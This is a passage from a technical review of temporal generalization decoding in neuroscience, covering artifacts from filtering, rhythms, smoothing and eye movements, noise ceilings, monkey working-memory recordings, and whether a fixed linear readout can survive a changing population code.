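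The same split explains some apparent reactivations. For decoders trained at about 150 milliseconds, performance dropped soon after the training time and then partly recovered, as if the early pattern had returned. A weighted sum of the scores from the two components accounted for more than 96 percent of the variance in this curve. The reversing rhythm causes the dip, and performance recovers as the rhythm's effect fades because the slower signal is still there. However, subtracting a local trend can itself leave reversed flanks around a brief response, so the split may have added to the reversals.

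Higgins and colleagues recommend removing all frequencies above a quarter of the sampling rate before decoding. At 100 samples per second, a 30 Hz component makes accuracy fluctuate at 60 Hz, which is too fast for that sampling rate and appears as a false 40 Hz rhythm. They also recommend giving the decoder the signal's rate of change as well as its current value, just as predicting a pendulum's motion requires both its velocity and its position. Matched accuracy then stays steady through the cycle. Combining all frequencies in this way also raised peak accuracy from 61.6 to 67.6 percent in the image recordings.

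This second control leaves the off-diagonal stripes in place, because value and rate of change both switch sign half a cycle later. Decoding the rhythm's power is a better check for the full matrix, because power does not switch sign. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* did this with electrodes on the surface of the human brain and found signs of a changing code in voltage and also in power, where sign reversals alone cannot explain them.

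A rhythm can also appear in a decoder's output without carrying any content. The human brain produces a strong background rhythm, alpha, at around 10 Hz. If its phase is random across trials, it cancels out in the averaged matrix, but each trial's decoder score still rises and falls with it. Van Ede (2026), in *Rhythms in Decoding Do Not Signal Pulsing Information*, argues that researchers in several recent studies mistook these fluctuations for information that switches on and off.

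*Contents of Visual Predictions Oscillate at Alpha Frequencies* (2025) trained decoders on shapes people saw and applied them to the 1.25 seconds before an expected shape appeared. It reported an alpha peak in the frequency spectrum of the decoders' output. Van Ede argues that the output would contain an alpha rhythm even if the information were constant. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because the background rhythm remains, and the shuffled data in that study also had an alpha peak. A larger peak in the unshuffled data wouldn't rule it out either, because a stable difference between contents could produce one. Van Ede offers an argument and an illustration but doesn't reanalyze the data, so the predictions may still oscillate, though a spectral peak in single-trial decoder output is poor evidence that they do.

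### High-pass filters

EEG and MEG signals drift slowly, for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers often remove the drift with a high-pass filter, which in effect subtracts a weighted average of the surrounding samples from each sample. If the surrounding samples include the response to a picture, the filter also subtracts some of that response from moments when the response was absent.

Suppose a picture produces a class difference of 1 for one second and 0 at all other times. The filter subtracts the plain average of the surrounding four seconds. The researcher then applies baseline correction, which subtracts the average signal just before the picture from the whole trial:

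| Class difference | Second before picture | During picture | Next second | More than 2 seconds after picture ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Filtered and baseline-corrected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

When data are filtered but not baseline-corrected, decoders trained and tested at the same time point can detect the picture before it appears, and a decoder trained while the picture is shown performs below chance before and after it. Baseline correction removes this impossible early decoding, which would have warned the researcher that filtering had distorted the data. It also makes the pattern reappear late in the trial with its original sign, which looks like a memory being reactivated.

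Van Driel, Olivers and Fahrenfort (2021), in *High-pass filtering artifacts in multivariate classification of neural time series data*, found such displaced patterns in real and simulated EEG from a working memory experiment. The patterns spread into periods with no real pattern, which was especially visible in generalization matrices and when the researchers also applied baseline correction. Even a cutoff of 0.05 Hz, where one cycle lasts 20 seconds, could cause the problem. Higher cutoffs used to be common. Acunzo, Mackenzie and van Rossum (2012), in *Systematic biases in early ERP and ERF components*, found that 80 of 185 relevant EEG and MEG publications used cutoffs above 0.1 Hz.

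Van Driel and colleagues recommend "trial-masked robust detrending". This method masks the parts of the recording that contain the trial's events, estimates the slow drift from the rest, and subtracts it. Without the mask, detrending displaced patterns much as filtering did. They add that filtering and detrending may both be unnecessary if the recording is clean and the signal strong.

Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, suspect that filters are largely responsible for the many published reports of below-chance transfer. The width of the reversal helps distinguish the effect of a filter from that of a rhythm. A filter with a cutoff of 0.1 Hz or less leaves reversed traces that last for seconds. It could not easily produce a dip that begins 25 milliseconds from the diagonal and ends by 75, so a rhythm better explains the image recordings.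 A long reversed patch in a memory delay gives more reason to suspect a filter.

### Weak signals and the highest transfer that noise allows

In the ramping example, inaccurate weights from the weak early signal lowered transfer although the class difference kept its direction. To tell whether a code has changed, a researcher needs to know how well a decoder could have transferred if it had not. The data can provide an estimate:

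1. Randomly split the trials of each content into two halves.
2. In each half, estimate the noise-whitened class difference at every time.
3. Compute the cosine between the two estimates for the same time. This is the split-half reliability, *r*(*t*).
4. Compute the cosine between the estimate for *t* in one half and the estimate for *t*′ in the other. If the direction is unchanged, this should be about √(*r*(*t*) × *r*(*t*′)), which is the noise ceiling.
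5. Divide the cosine from step 4 by the ceiling to estimate the true cosine.

For example, with 50 axes and 100 trials per content in each half, ideal weights might give a d′ of 0.5 early in the trial and 2 late. The expected reliability is *d*²/(*d*² + 2*n*/*N*), where *d* is the ideal d′, *n* the number of axes and *N* the number of trials per content in each half. Here 2*n*/*N* is 1, so the reliability is 0.2 early and 0.8 late, and the ceiling is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. A perfectly stable code would therefore give a measured cosine of 0.4 between early and late. A measured cosine of 0.2 would point to a true cosine of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, or a turn of 60 degrees.

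The same reliabilities give the highest transfer we can expect from a decoder. If the early decoder is trained on one half of the trials and the code is stable, its d′ late in the trial is 2 × √0.2 = 0.89, an AUC of 0.74. The matched late decoder has a d′ of 2 × √0.8 = 1.79, an AUC of 0.90. A researcher who ignored this ceiling might divide 0.89 by 1.79, get 0.5 and report that the code had turned by 60 degrees, even though it was stable.

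The ceiling is uncertain. With 50 axes, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a true reliability of 0.2 could easily be estimated as near zero in one person's data. Averaging over many splits and participants reduces this uncertainty. If the reliability is still not clearly above zero, failed transfer provides no evidence that the code changed.

Sandhaeger and Siegel propose a similar reference for the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, here the product of whitened class differences estimated from separate trials. In the example, its expected value is 0.25 when both estimates come from the early time and 4 when both come from the late time. If the direction is unchanged, the value between the two times should be the geometric mean, √(0.25 × 4) = 1. Many studies instead compare transfer with the smaller of the two matched values, here 0.25.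 A measured value of 0.5 would pass that test, although it is half of what a stable code should give.

In simulations, the geometric mean was the more accurate reference when signal strengths differed, though it was still too low for very weak signals. Sandhaeger and Siegel warn against using it for classification accuracy, which does not grow in proportion to the signal. They applied it to MEG recordings of 19 people watching moving dots at two levels of contrast. The pattern that encoded contrast changed soon after the dots appeared, then was largely stable while the dots stayed on the screen.

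A transfer score significantly below the reference is evidence that the code changed, but the lack of a significant drop is only weak evidence of stability. For example, *Temporal Dynamics of Ensemble Face Representations Under Magnocellular- and Parvocellular-Biased Visual Inputs* calls a code stable if transfer is above chance and not significantly below either matched score, so that label depends partly on this weak evidence.

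### Smoothing and overlapping windows

Researchers often smooth their data to make decoding easier. *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection*, for example, reports generally higher EEG decoding accuracy after removing frequencies above 30 Hz. But smoothing also mixes signals from neighboring time points, which widens the diagonal.

A moving average can make a changing code look stable. Suppose a code changes completely from each sample to the next, with equally strong, perpendicular patterns. If each slice is an average over a window of width *W*, two slices separated by Δ share a fraction 1 − Δ/*W* of their samples, which is also the cosine between their class differences. With a 100-millisecond window, the cosine is still 0.5 at a separation of 50 milliseconds and reaches zero only at 100. Keeping training and test trials separate does not prevent this, because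 averaging mixes signal from neighboring times within every trial. Smoothing can also hide real changes. A 100-millisecond average completely removes a 10 Hz rhythm, along with any reversals it would have caused.

The overlapping windows in the face study just mentioned do not widen the diagonal in this way, because each sample in a window has its own weights, and shifting the window pairs every weight with later data.

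A band no wider than the averaging window is therefore no evidence of a lasting pattern. Researchers can repeat the analysis with a narrower window and see whether the band shrinks too. Filters may spread the signal further than a moving average does. To measure that spread, researchers can run a brief artificial pulse through the same processing and see how wide it becomes.

### Eye movements and other steady correlates

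Any bodily state that depends on the remembered content and stays constant, such as where a person is looking, can produce a large square in the matrix even without a stable memory code.

Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, found this in their own MEG data. Volunteers saw a striped pattern at one of three angles for about a fifth of a second, then kept it in mind for eight seconds or rotated it mentally. When volunteers only kept it in mind, decoders trained 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the pattern appeared worked for the whole delay, giving the correct angle an average probability of about 37 percent, against 33 percent by chance.

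The researchers then trained decoders only on the horizontal and vertical position of the eyes. The matrix looked similar, though the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.069). The volunteers tended to look slightly along the stripes, on average 0.23 degrees away from where they had been looking before the trial. When they mentally rotated the pattern, their gaze followed the rotation up to about 60 degrees. The researchers had already used a standard cleaning step to remove signals caused by eye movements, but it was apparently not enough.

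Gaze can affect the recordings in several ways. The eyeball is electrically charged, and MEG sensors pick up its rotation. Looking elsewhere also shifts the image on the retina, which changes activity in the visual cortex, and some brain areas represent gaze position itself. Finding the signal in the visual cortex therefore does not rule out eye movements as its source.

As a control, Mostert and colleagues trained new decoders on a separate task in which volunteers watched for a flicker at the center of the screen while striped patterns appeared around it. In this task, gaze did not vary detectably with the angle of the stripes. When applied to the memory task, these decoders worked for only a little over a second. Eye movements are therefore a likely explanation for the eight-second square, but not a proven one, because the memory could also have been stored in a different pattern from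 the one that seeing the stripes produces.

Asking people to keep their eyes still does not solve the problem. Linde-Domingo and Spitzer (2023), in *Geometry of visuospatial working memory information in miniature gaze patterns*, gave 41 participants immediate feedback when they looked away, and still found that gaze shifts of less than one degree reflected the remembered angle. In *Linking Cognitive Integrity to Working Memory Dynamics in the Aging Human Brain*, gaze also reflected a remembered location, with different precision in people with mild cognitive impairment than in healthy people, so eye movements could also distort comparisons between groups.

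However, informative eye movements do not always contaminate the brain data. *A direct neural signature of serial dependence in working memory* found that gaze depended on the remembered direction of motion but had no systematic relationship with the MEG signals. Researchers should therefore record gaze, build a temporal generalization matrix from gaze alone, and test whether gaze predicts the neural decoder's output.

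The table lists the main effects covered here, with the controls that address them.

| Effect | Appearance in the matrix | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Variable timing | Later stages blur into a block, and abrupt changes look gradual | Align trials to the response, or use TUDA and check its timings against behavior |
| Rhythm locked to the stimulus | Patches or stripes above and below chance, or a dip and recovery that resembles reactivation | Decode the slow signal and the rhythm's power separately |
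| Background rhythm | No stripes in the averaged matrix, but a rhythm in single-trial scores | None established; shuffling labels is not enough |
| High-pass filtering | Decoding before the stimulus, long reversed patches, or a false late return | Trial-masked robust detrending, or no filtering if the data are clean |
| Weak training signal | Poor transfer although the direction is unchanged | Compare transfer with the noise ceiling |
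| Smoothing | A diagonal band about as wide as the window | Repeat with narrower windows |
| Eye movements | A square that can last the whole delay | Decode gaze alone, and train on a task in which gaze does not reveal the content |

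## Recordings of single neurons in monkeys

Spike counts avoid some of these problems. Researchers filter an electrode's voltage to detect spikes, but they don't filter the counts, so filtering can't move a pattern to another part of the trial. Each axis of the activity space represents one neuron, so researchers can also check which neurons were responsible when a code changed. Smoothing, weak signals and eye movements are still problems. Eye movements remain because a monkey that "fixates" only has to keep its gaze inside a window, which was several degrees wide in some of these experiments.

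Nearly all the experiments concern working memory, the ability to keep information available for a few seconds after it has disappeared from view.

### A category that moves between neurons

Meyers and colleagues analyzed recordings from two monkeys that judged whether two pictures showed the same kind of animal. The pictures were computer-made blends of three cats and three dogs. The first appeared for 600 milliseconds, the second followed after a one-second delay, and the monkey released a lever if they matched. The recordings covered 443 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex and 525 in the prefrontal cortex. Each run of the analysis used the firing rates of 256 neurons drawn at random from one area, measured in 150-millisecond windows. The researchers trained the decoder on pictures derived from two of the cats and two of the dogs and tested it on pictures derived from the remaining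 cat and dog, so it could not easily succeed by recognizing particular visual features.

In the prefrontal cortex, decoders hardly transferred between different periods of the trial. In the inferior temporal cortex, decoders trained while the first picture was visible also worked after the second one appeared, and vice versa. This may reflect a lasting category code, but the researchers point out that visual features shared by the two pictures could also explain it.

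A weak training signal probably doesn't explain the poor transfer. If a single pattern carried the category throughout, the decoder trained when accuracy peaked would have the least noisy weights, and at any other time it should do at least as well as the decoder trained at that time. Instead, the best decoder at every test time was the one trained at that time.

The pattern might also have changed because the same neurons' responses faded at different rates. To test this, Meyers and colleagues removed the 64 neurons that best separated cats from dogs in one window, then used the remaining 192 to train and test a separate decoder within each window. Accuracy fell in the window used for the selection but stayed much the same in nearly all the others, even at other moments while the same picture was on the screen, so different neurons carried the category information at different times.

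A little of this contrast is due to chance. Some neurons make the top 64 because of noise in the training trials, and removing them leaves that window with unusually poor training data. But if the code had been stable, removing that window's best neurons should have lowered accuracy in the other windows too. A changing code is also more plausible because few neurons were needed at any one time. After the second picture appeared, the eight best prefrontal neurons gave an accuracy of 78.2 percent, against 79.4 percent for all 256.

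### Rapid change, then a stable delay

Stokes and colleagues followed the changes at a finer time scale. Two monkeys learned to match three cue pictures to three target pictures. On each trial, a cue appeared for half a second. After a delay of 400 to 800 milliseconds, other pictures appeared one at a time, with similar delays between them. The monkey had to wait for the right target before moving its eyes. The researchers recorded 627 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, without selecting them for their responses, and averaged activity over 50-millisecond windows.

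For each pair of cues, they computed every neuron's difference in firing rate from half of the trials. Their score is the correlation between these 627 differences and those from the other half, at the same time or another time. This score is close to a cosine between two class differences, and on the diagonal it measures split-half reliability, which sets the noise ceiling.

| Training window, after cue onset | Test times with scores above chance |
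|---|---|
| 100–150 ms | About 100–200 ms |
| 200–250 ms | At least 150–300 ms, but back to chance before the cue disappeared at 500 ms |
| 400–450 ms | Into the delay |

The earliest pattern's failure at later times is convincing because the matched score kept rising until about 230 milliseconds and then stayed fairly level into the delay. The pattern from 100–150 milliseconds scored at chance at 230 milliseconds. If the code had been stable, it would have scored higher there than in its own window, because more reliable test data raise the highest possible score. Windows less than 50 milliseconds apart share some data, so this pattern may have been even briefer than the table suggests.

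By about 400 milliseconds, the population's activity was changing no faster than before the cue. Average firing had largely returned to its pre-cue level by the time the cue disappeared, but the cue's identity could still be decoded. Stokes and colleagues therefore describe a rapid series of states that settles into a stable state with little activity.

That stable state did not resemble the response to the target the monkey was waiting for. Decoders trained during the cue and the delay failed at every moment of the target response, although matched decoders could tell the targets apart. The researchers suggest that the cue temporarily retunes the network so that the next picture leads to the right decision. In support of this, they found that a neutral picture, which was never a target, produced different activity depending on the cue before it. The response to a possible target also changed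 quickly. It showed which picture had appeared from about 90 milliseconds, and from about 140 milliseconds it also showed whether that picture was the target, in a form that generalized across pictures.

Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo found much more transfer between time windows in their motion task, where the code changed only partly. They pooled 272 lateral prefrontal neurons and used 40-millisecond windows. From 240 milliseconds after the moving dots appeared until the end of the delay, decoders trained in one window and tested in another almost always performed above chance, though often worse than decoders trained and tested in the same window.

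A mixture of stable and changing neurons would produce this result. If the stable neurons contribute half of the squared length of the whitened class difference at both times, and the other half moves to neurons that were silent before, the cosine is 0.5, the same as after a 60-degree rotation. Transfer then stays above chance but falls clearly below the matched score.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. By 240 milliseconds, the earliest pattern that Stokes and colleagues found had already disappeared. The monkeys also had to use the information differently in the two tasks. They could remember a direction of motion as it was, while a cue picture mattered only because it indicated a different picture. Consistent with this, decoders trained on visible directions also worked on remembered ones, though less well than decoders trained on remembered directions.

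The code could change even while the stimulus stayed constant. On trials where the dots stayed visible, they moved in the same way throughout, but the stable part of the matrix was mostly confined to the delay and did not extend back into the first second. Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo suggest that this is because the monkeys did not learn whether the dots would vanish until the end of that second.

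### Neurons that join, leave or change their preference

The direction of a class difference can change in two ways. Neurons can start or stop responding to the content, each keeping its own preference, or they can change which content they prefer. Joining and leaving can't produce a reversed code. Write neuron *i*'s class difference as *g*ᵢ*a*ᵢ(*t*), where *g*ᵢ is its fixed preference and *a*ᵢ(*t*), which is never negative, is the strength of its involvement at time *t*. If the neurons' noise is independent and equally large, the cosine between two times has the same sign as

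∑ *g*ᵢ² *a*ᵢ(*t*) *a*ᵢ(*t*′)

and this sum is never below zero. It reaches zero when no neuron takes part at both times. A negative cosine requires neurons that change their preference.

Spaak and colleagues looked for both kinds of change in three versions of the remembered-location task. They counted a code as changing only where transfer was significantly below both matched scores. The first version was the one described earlier, with four locations and a fixed delay. The second, with 139 neurons, had eight locations and delays of unpredictable length. In both, the code changed during the cue and shortly afterwards. It became stable about 1 second after cue onset in the first version and about 0.8 seconds after it in the second. In the first version, it changed again around the eye movement. The third version, with 101 neurons, added an attention task that the monkeys had to perform at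 the same time, and the early change still occurred.

They then took the neurons that were selective for location at both times and counted those whose preferred location moved by more than one step. A step was 90 degrees with four locations and 45 degrees with eight.

| Period | Four locations | Eight locations |
|---|---|---|
| During the cue | 8 of 136 (6%) | 24 of 92 (26%) |
| During the delay | 10 of 189 (5%) | 13 of 73 (18%) |
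| Over the longer trial | 83 of 324 (26%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |

Chance would give about 5 percent. So with four locations, neurons changed preference mostly between periods of the trial and hardly at all within them. The numbers were higher with eight locations, perhaps because smaller shifts can be detected. Even then, the changes within the delay came mainly in its first 0.6 seconds.

Neurons also became active in a consistent order. When the researchers split the trials in half, the neurons' peak firing times in the two halves had correlations of 0.66 and 0.70 in the first two versions. To see how much each process contributed, they simulated spikes from the neurons' average responses, then repeated the simulation with each neuron's preference fixed and only the strength of that preference free to vary. In the second simulation, transfer fell less steeply as the time between training and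 test grew, but much of the decline remained. Neurons joining and leaving therefore accounted for a substantial part of the dynamic code.

The changing code preserved the relations between locations. In the eight-location version, the distances between population responses to pairs of locations during the cue had a correlation of 0.91 with the same distances during the delay. Neighboring locations still produced similar activity and distant ones dissimilar activity, but the directions in activity space that separated them partly changed. A decoder with fixed weights depends on those directions, so it may transfer poorly even when the distances are preserved.

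### Reversed tuning and slow neurons

Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, did find a reversal. Two monkeys saw a location cue for half a second. After a one-second delay, another cue showed how much juice a correct response would earn, and after a further one-second delay the monkeys looked at the remembered location. On other trials, the two cues came in the opposite order. The researchers recorded 694 neurons from four prefrontal areas without selecting them for responsiveness. Only the 139 neurons in the ventrolateral area, on the lower side of the prefrontal cortex, encoded the location throughout the delays.

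They also measured how slowly each neuron's activity fluctuated before the first cue. They counted spikes in 50-millisecond bins, computed how strongly the counts at different bins correlated across trials, and fitted the decline of this correlation with

*R*(lag) = *A*(exp(−lag/τ) + *B*)

where τ is the neuron's intrinsic timescale. A large τ means that a neuron firing more than usual at one moment tends to do so for some time. The measurement comes from a period when the monkey has nothing to remember yet, so it can't simply reflect the memory. The fit worked for 111 ventrolateral neurons, which the researchers divided at the median.

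In the slow half, the pattern for location was stable during the first delay. But it correlated negatively with the pattern during the cue, so a neuron that had favored a location while the cue was visible tended to favor the opposite locations in the delay. The pattern for reward size reversed in the same way when the reward cue came first. None of the other three areas showed such a reversal.

Two choices in the analysis made the reversal visible. First, the researchers used a correlation score much like that of Stokes and colleagues, with 200-millisecond windows. A correlation can go down to −1, whereas accuracy has little room to fall below chance, which is 12.5 percent with eight locations. Second, they subtracted each neuron's average over all locations, leaving only the differences between locations. The negative correlation appeared only after this step. Raw firing rates correlated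 positively between the cue and the delay, because neurons that fire a lot tend to do so throughout the trial.

Cavanagh and colleagues suggest that reversed tuning might help the brain separate what it sees from what it remembers, or that it is part of how information enters memory. The recordings don't distinguish between these ideas. The evidence for the reversal comes from about 55 slow neurons in two animals, so the size of the reversal is less certain than its direction.

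The reward cue then disrupted the stable pattern. Location became harder to decode, many neurons that had encoded it began to encode the reward, and decoders showed no lasting transfer between the first and second delays. Of the neurons selective for location during the cue, about 18 percent were selective for location alone by the end of the second delay. If the task had ended after the first delay, the memory code would have appeared stable.

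Wasmuht, Spaak and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic neuronal dynamics predict distinct functional roles during working memory*, used the same measure of timescale in a different task. Two monkeys looked at two to five colored squares for 800 milliseconds, waited 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, and then had to find the one square that had changed color. The recordings covered 583 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, 323 in the frontal eye fields (an area that helps control eye movements) and 281 in the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, which lies further back and is also involved in eye movements and attention. About half of these neurons had a timescale that could be used in the analysis.

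In the lateral prefrontal cortex, slow neurons carried more information during the delay, and their decoding scores stayed above chance across the whole task. For fast neurons, decoding dropped to chance when decoders were transferred between the sample and the delay, or between different times within the delay. But fast neurons tended to carry the information earlier. Slow neurons in the frontal eye fields had an especially stable code, which held from the sample into the delay. This code was unlikely to reflect a planned eye movement, because the monkeys couldn't yet know which square would change. In LIP, slow neurons had a stable code while the squares were visible, but the combined information about color and location could no longer be decoded in the delay.

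Transfer was poor in fast neurons partly because they carried less information during the delay. This lowered their noise ceiling, so even a stable code would have transferred less well. A separate test gives better evidence that their activity changed. Wasmuht and colleagues asked whether the rise and fall of each neuron's firing over 200 milliseconds was specific to the remembered item and repeated in separate halves of the trials. During part of the delay, fast prefrontal neurons scored higher on this test than slow ones, despite carrying less information overall. The researchers describe a continuum of timescales between fast and slow neurons.

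### Persistent activity or a dynamic code

According to the persistent-activity view, the brain remembers something by keeping the neurons that represent it firing. In the standard model, similarly tuned neurons excite one another while inhibition suppresses neurons with other preferences, so activity can outlast the stimulus. Curtis and Sprague (2021), in *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, trace the view to recordings from the 1970s onward. In classic work on remembered locations, prefrontal neurons fired throughout a three- or six-second delay, mostly for one or two locations each. They fired less before the monkey made an error.

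Supporters of the dynamic view accept that the activity carries the memory's content but doubt that the same pattern has to last. Meyers and colleagues write that small groups of neurons continually pass the information to one another. Stokes and colleagues, along with Spaak and colleagues, describe a changing response that leads to a stable delay state, and allow that the memory itself may depend on temporary changes in synapses. Cavanagh and colleagues think that persistence in single neurons steadies a changing population process.

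Both sides can draw on experiments that use the cat-and-dog task. *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited* (Funahashi, 2015) cites the original studies as support for the idea that the prefrontal cortex temporarily stores information through delay activity. Meyers and colleagues used recordings from the task to argue for a changing code. The original studies found category information during the delay, which doesn't require the same neurons to carry it throughout.

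Curtis and Sprague acknowledge that a fully dynamic code would challenge the standard model, because any area receiving the information would have to track how each neuron's tuning changed. But they argue that some of the change may not affect a fixed readout, as Murray and colleagues proposed with their "stable subspace", and that some neurons stay stable while others change. They also think researchers have focused too much on the prefrontal cortex. About half of the neurons in the frontal eye fields and LIP are active during the delay, compared with about a tenth around the principal sulcus, the groove where much of the classic prefrontal work was done. In one experiment they cite, a distracting stimulus changed the pattern of activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex but not in the frontal eye fields of the same monkeys. They argue that the standard model would need no revision if it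 applied to those other areas.

The results from Wasmuht and colleagues support this for the frontal eye fields but not for LIP, where memory information was weak or absent during the delay. Curtis and Sprague also count successful decoding from human brain scans as evidence of persistent activity, because it requires some parts of the brain to be more active for one content than for another. This definition is broad, because matched decoders also succeed when the code is dynamic.

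Much of the remaining disagreement comes from when and where researchers looked:

| Recordings | Where the code changed | Where it was stable |
|---|---|---|
| Meyers and colleagues, prefrontal cortex | Throughout the trial | No clear stable period |
| Stokes and colleagues, lateral prefrontal cortex | First 400 ms or so after the cue | Delay |
| Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo, lateral prefrontal cortex | Partly, within the delay | Above-chance transfer from 240 ms onward |
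| Spaak and colleagues, lateral prefrontal cortex | Cue, early delay and eye movement | Later delay |
| Cavanagh and colleagues, slow ventrolateral neurons | Reversal after the cue, and again after the reward cue | First delay |
| Wasmuht and colleagues, slow lateral prefrontal neurons | Partly, between sample and delay | Delay |
| Wasmuht and colleagues, slow neurons in the frontal eye fields | Little | Sample and delay |

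Most of the change in the code occurs while the brain is taking in a stimulus, responding to a new one or preparing a movement. The code is usually most stable during a delay without interruptions. This explains much of the dispute, because two researchers recording the same neurons can reach opposite conclusions if one studies the late delay and the other studies the first half second after a cue. It doesn't explain all of it, since Meyers and colleagues found changes within the delay, and the code for remembered directions of motion was only partly stable.

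The choice of neurons also affects the results. Spaak and colleagues searched for neurons selective for location and recorded others when they found none, so their sample probably contains more strongly tuned neurons than an unselected one. This makes their percentages hard to compare with those from other laboratories. Selecting neurons after the recording can have an even larger effect. The matrix for a single area can be largely stable or largely dynamic, depending on whether the analysis includes only the slow or only the fast neurons.

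### What pooling neurons from separate sessions can hide

Most of these matrices come from pseudo-populations, whose neurons may have been recorded weeks apart. Meyers and colleagues say that pooling neurons this way could change the absolute amount of information but most likely not their comparisons across time and brain areas. That is reasonable for each neuron's average class difference, but less certain for the best possible readout, because the best weights depend on shared noise. The early decoder in the earlier example of two neurons with a noise correlation of 0.5 had an AUC of 0.30 late in the trial. If the neurons had been recorded on different days, their noise would have looked independent and the AUC would have been 0.50.

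Pooling neurons from separate recordings also hides the timing of activity on single trials. If abrupt switches happen at different times on different trials, they can look gradual in the average, and only simultaneous recordings can show whether the neurons switch together on each trial.

A similar problem affects persistent activity. Some researchers argue that neurons fire in short bursts during the delay and that steady activity appears only after averaging over trials. Curtis and Sprague reply that the standard model never required single neurons to fire steadily, because a changing set of similarly tuned neurons can sustain the population's activity. That works only if the neurons don't all burst together. Suppose 100 neurons prefer the remembered location, and each is active for 30 percent of the delay. If their bursts are independent, about 30 neurons are active at any moment and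 the memory is always readable. If they all burst together, it is readable only 30 percent of the time. A pseudo-population, which combines neurons from different trials, would show about 30 active neurons at every moment in both cases, because the bursts no longer line up.

Pooling may also remove more shared noise from some neurons than from others. Wasmuht and colleagues measured how much neurons recorded on the same electrode contact fluctuated together. In the frontal eye fields and LIP, slower neurons shared more of their fluctuations with their neighbors (correlations with τ of 0.28 and 0.33), but the lateral prefrontal cortex showed no such relationship. In the frontal eye fields, pooling therefore removes the most shared noise from the neurons with the most stable code. If that noise lies along the direction that separates the classes, a pooled analysis will overestimate how reliably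 those neurons carry the memory on a single trial.

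## Whether one fixed readout can work while the population pattern changes

Curtis and Sprague argue that some changes in the population pattern may leave a fixed readout unaffected. A generalization matrix alone can't show whether they are right. Each off-diagonal cell tests the weights that worked best at one moment on data from another. If those weights fail, a different set might still work at both moments, and a downstream area could use that set.

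Two examples show how large this gap can be. In both, the noise is independent across axes and has a standard deviation of 1 on each, so the length of a class difference equals its matched d′.

Suppose the class difference has a part of length 1 that always points the same way, and a part of length 2 that moves to a new perpendicular axis at every time point. A readout that uses only the stable part has a d′ of 1 and an AUC of 0.76 at every time point, however long the rest keeps moving. Matched decoders use the total length, √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, and reach an AUC of 0.94. A transferred decoder does worse than either because it puts most of its weight on an axis that no longer carries the content. The cosine between any two class differences is 1/5, so its d′ is 0.45 and its AUC is 0.62. From the matrix, the code would seem to have turned by 78 degrees, even though part of the class difference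 never changes direction.

A fixed readout can work even when the patterns have no stable part. Suppose four class-difference patterns of length 2 follow one another, each perpendicular to the other three. Matched decoders have an AUC of 0.92 and transferred decoders are at chance, so the matrix is above chance only on the diagonal. A fixed readout can use the sum of the four patterns as its weights. The sum has length 4, and its dot product with each pattern is also 4, which gives a d′ of 4/4 = 1 and an AUC of again 0.76 at all four times. This is lower than the matched decoders' AUC because, at any moment, three of the four axes add only noise.

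### When a fixed readout exists

For a finite set of times, a single linear readout can score A above B on average at every time if and only if zero lies outside the convex hull of the class differences. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of these differences, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For three class differences, it is the triangle with those three points as its corners.

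If some readout gives every class difference a positive score, it also gives every average of them a positive score, so none of the averages can be zero. Conversely, if zero lies outside the region, let *p* be the point of the region closest to zero. With *p* as the weights, every class difference scores at least ‖*p*‖², because if one scored less, moving slightly from *p* toward it would reach a point closer to zero.

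With the simple noise assumed here, the distance ‖*p*‖ is also the highest d′ that one fixed readout can guarantee at every time. For *K* perpendicular patterns of length 2, ‖*p*‖ is 2/√*K*. With 100 such patterns, d′ is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.56, so a fixed readout exists but is nearly useless. In the example with a stable part, the distance is √(1 + 4/*K*), which never falls below 1. If the noise is correlated, the distance must be measured after whitening.

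No fixed readout can work if the class difference exactly reverses, because some weighted average of a difference and its opposite is always zero. A fixed readout can also be impossible when no two patterns are opposites. For example, three patterns of equal length that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, average to zero. A class difference that rotates through a full circle with a rhythm also averages to zero.

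Below-chance transfer, on the other hand, is compatible with a fixed readout. Two patterns of length 2 that lie 120 degrees apart give a transferred AUC of 0.24, but the direction halfway between them works at both times:

| Class differences | Matched AUC | Transferred AUC | Fixed readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable part of length 1, moving part of length 2 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Four perpendicular patterns of length 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
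| Two patterns of length 2, 120 degrees apart | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Two patterns of length 2, exactly opposite | 0.92 | 0.08 | None |

The condition is easy to meet in a large population. With 500 neurons and 50 estimated class differences, noise alone will make the estimates linearly independent, so no weighted average of them can be zero. Only held-out trials can therefore show whether a fixed readout works.

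AUC compares only trials at the same moment, but a neuron with a fixed firing threshold also has to separate an A trial at one second from a B trial at three seconds. This stricter requirement can be met only if the convex hull of A's average responses over all times does not overlap the convex hull of B's. A rise in firing for both contents, which leaves the AUC unchanged, can therefore make the fixed threshold misclassify trials. A downstream area could avoid this if its inhibition followed the overall level of activity, or if its weights canceled the shift.

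### Training one decoder on all times

The direct test is to train one decoder on data pooled from all time points, then test it at each time point separately on trials left out of the training entirely. To test whether one direction works, the researcher first subtracts the average over both contents at each time point, but those averages have to stay in the data to test whether one threshold works too.

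The pooled decoder's score at each time should be compared with the matched decoder's. The comparison slightly favors the pooled decoder, because it is trained on many more samples. If the code is stable, the pooled decoder can even beat the matched decoders.

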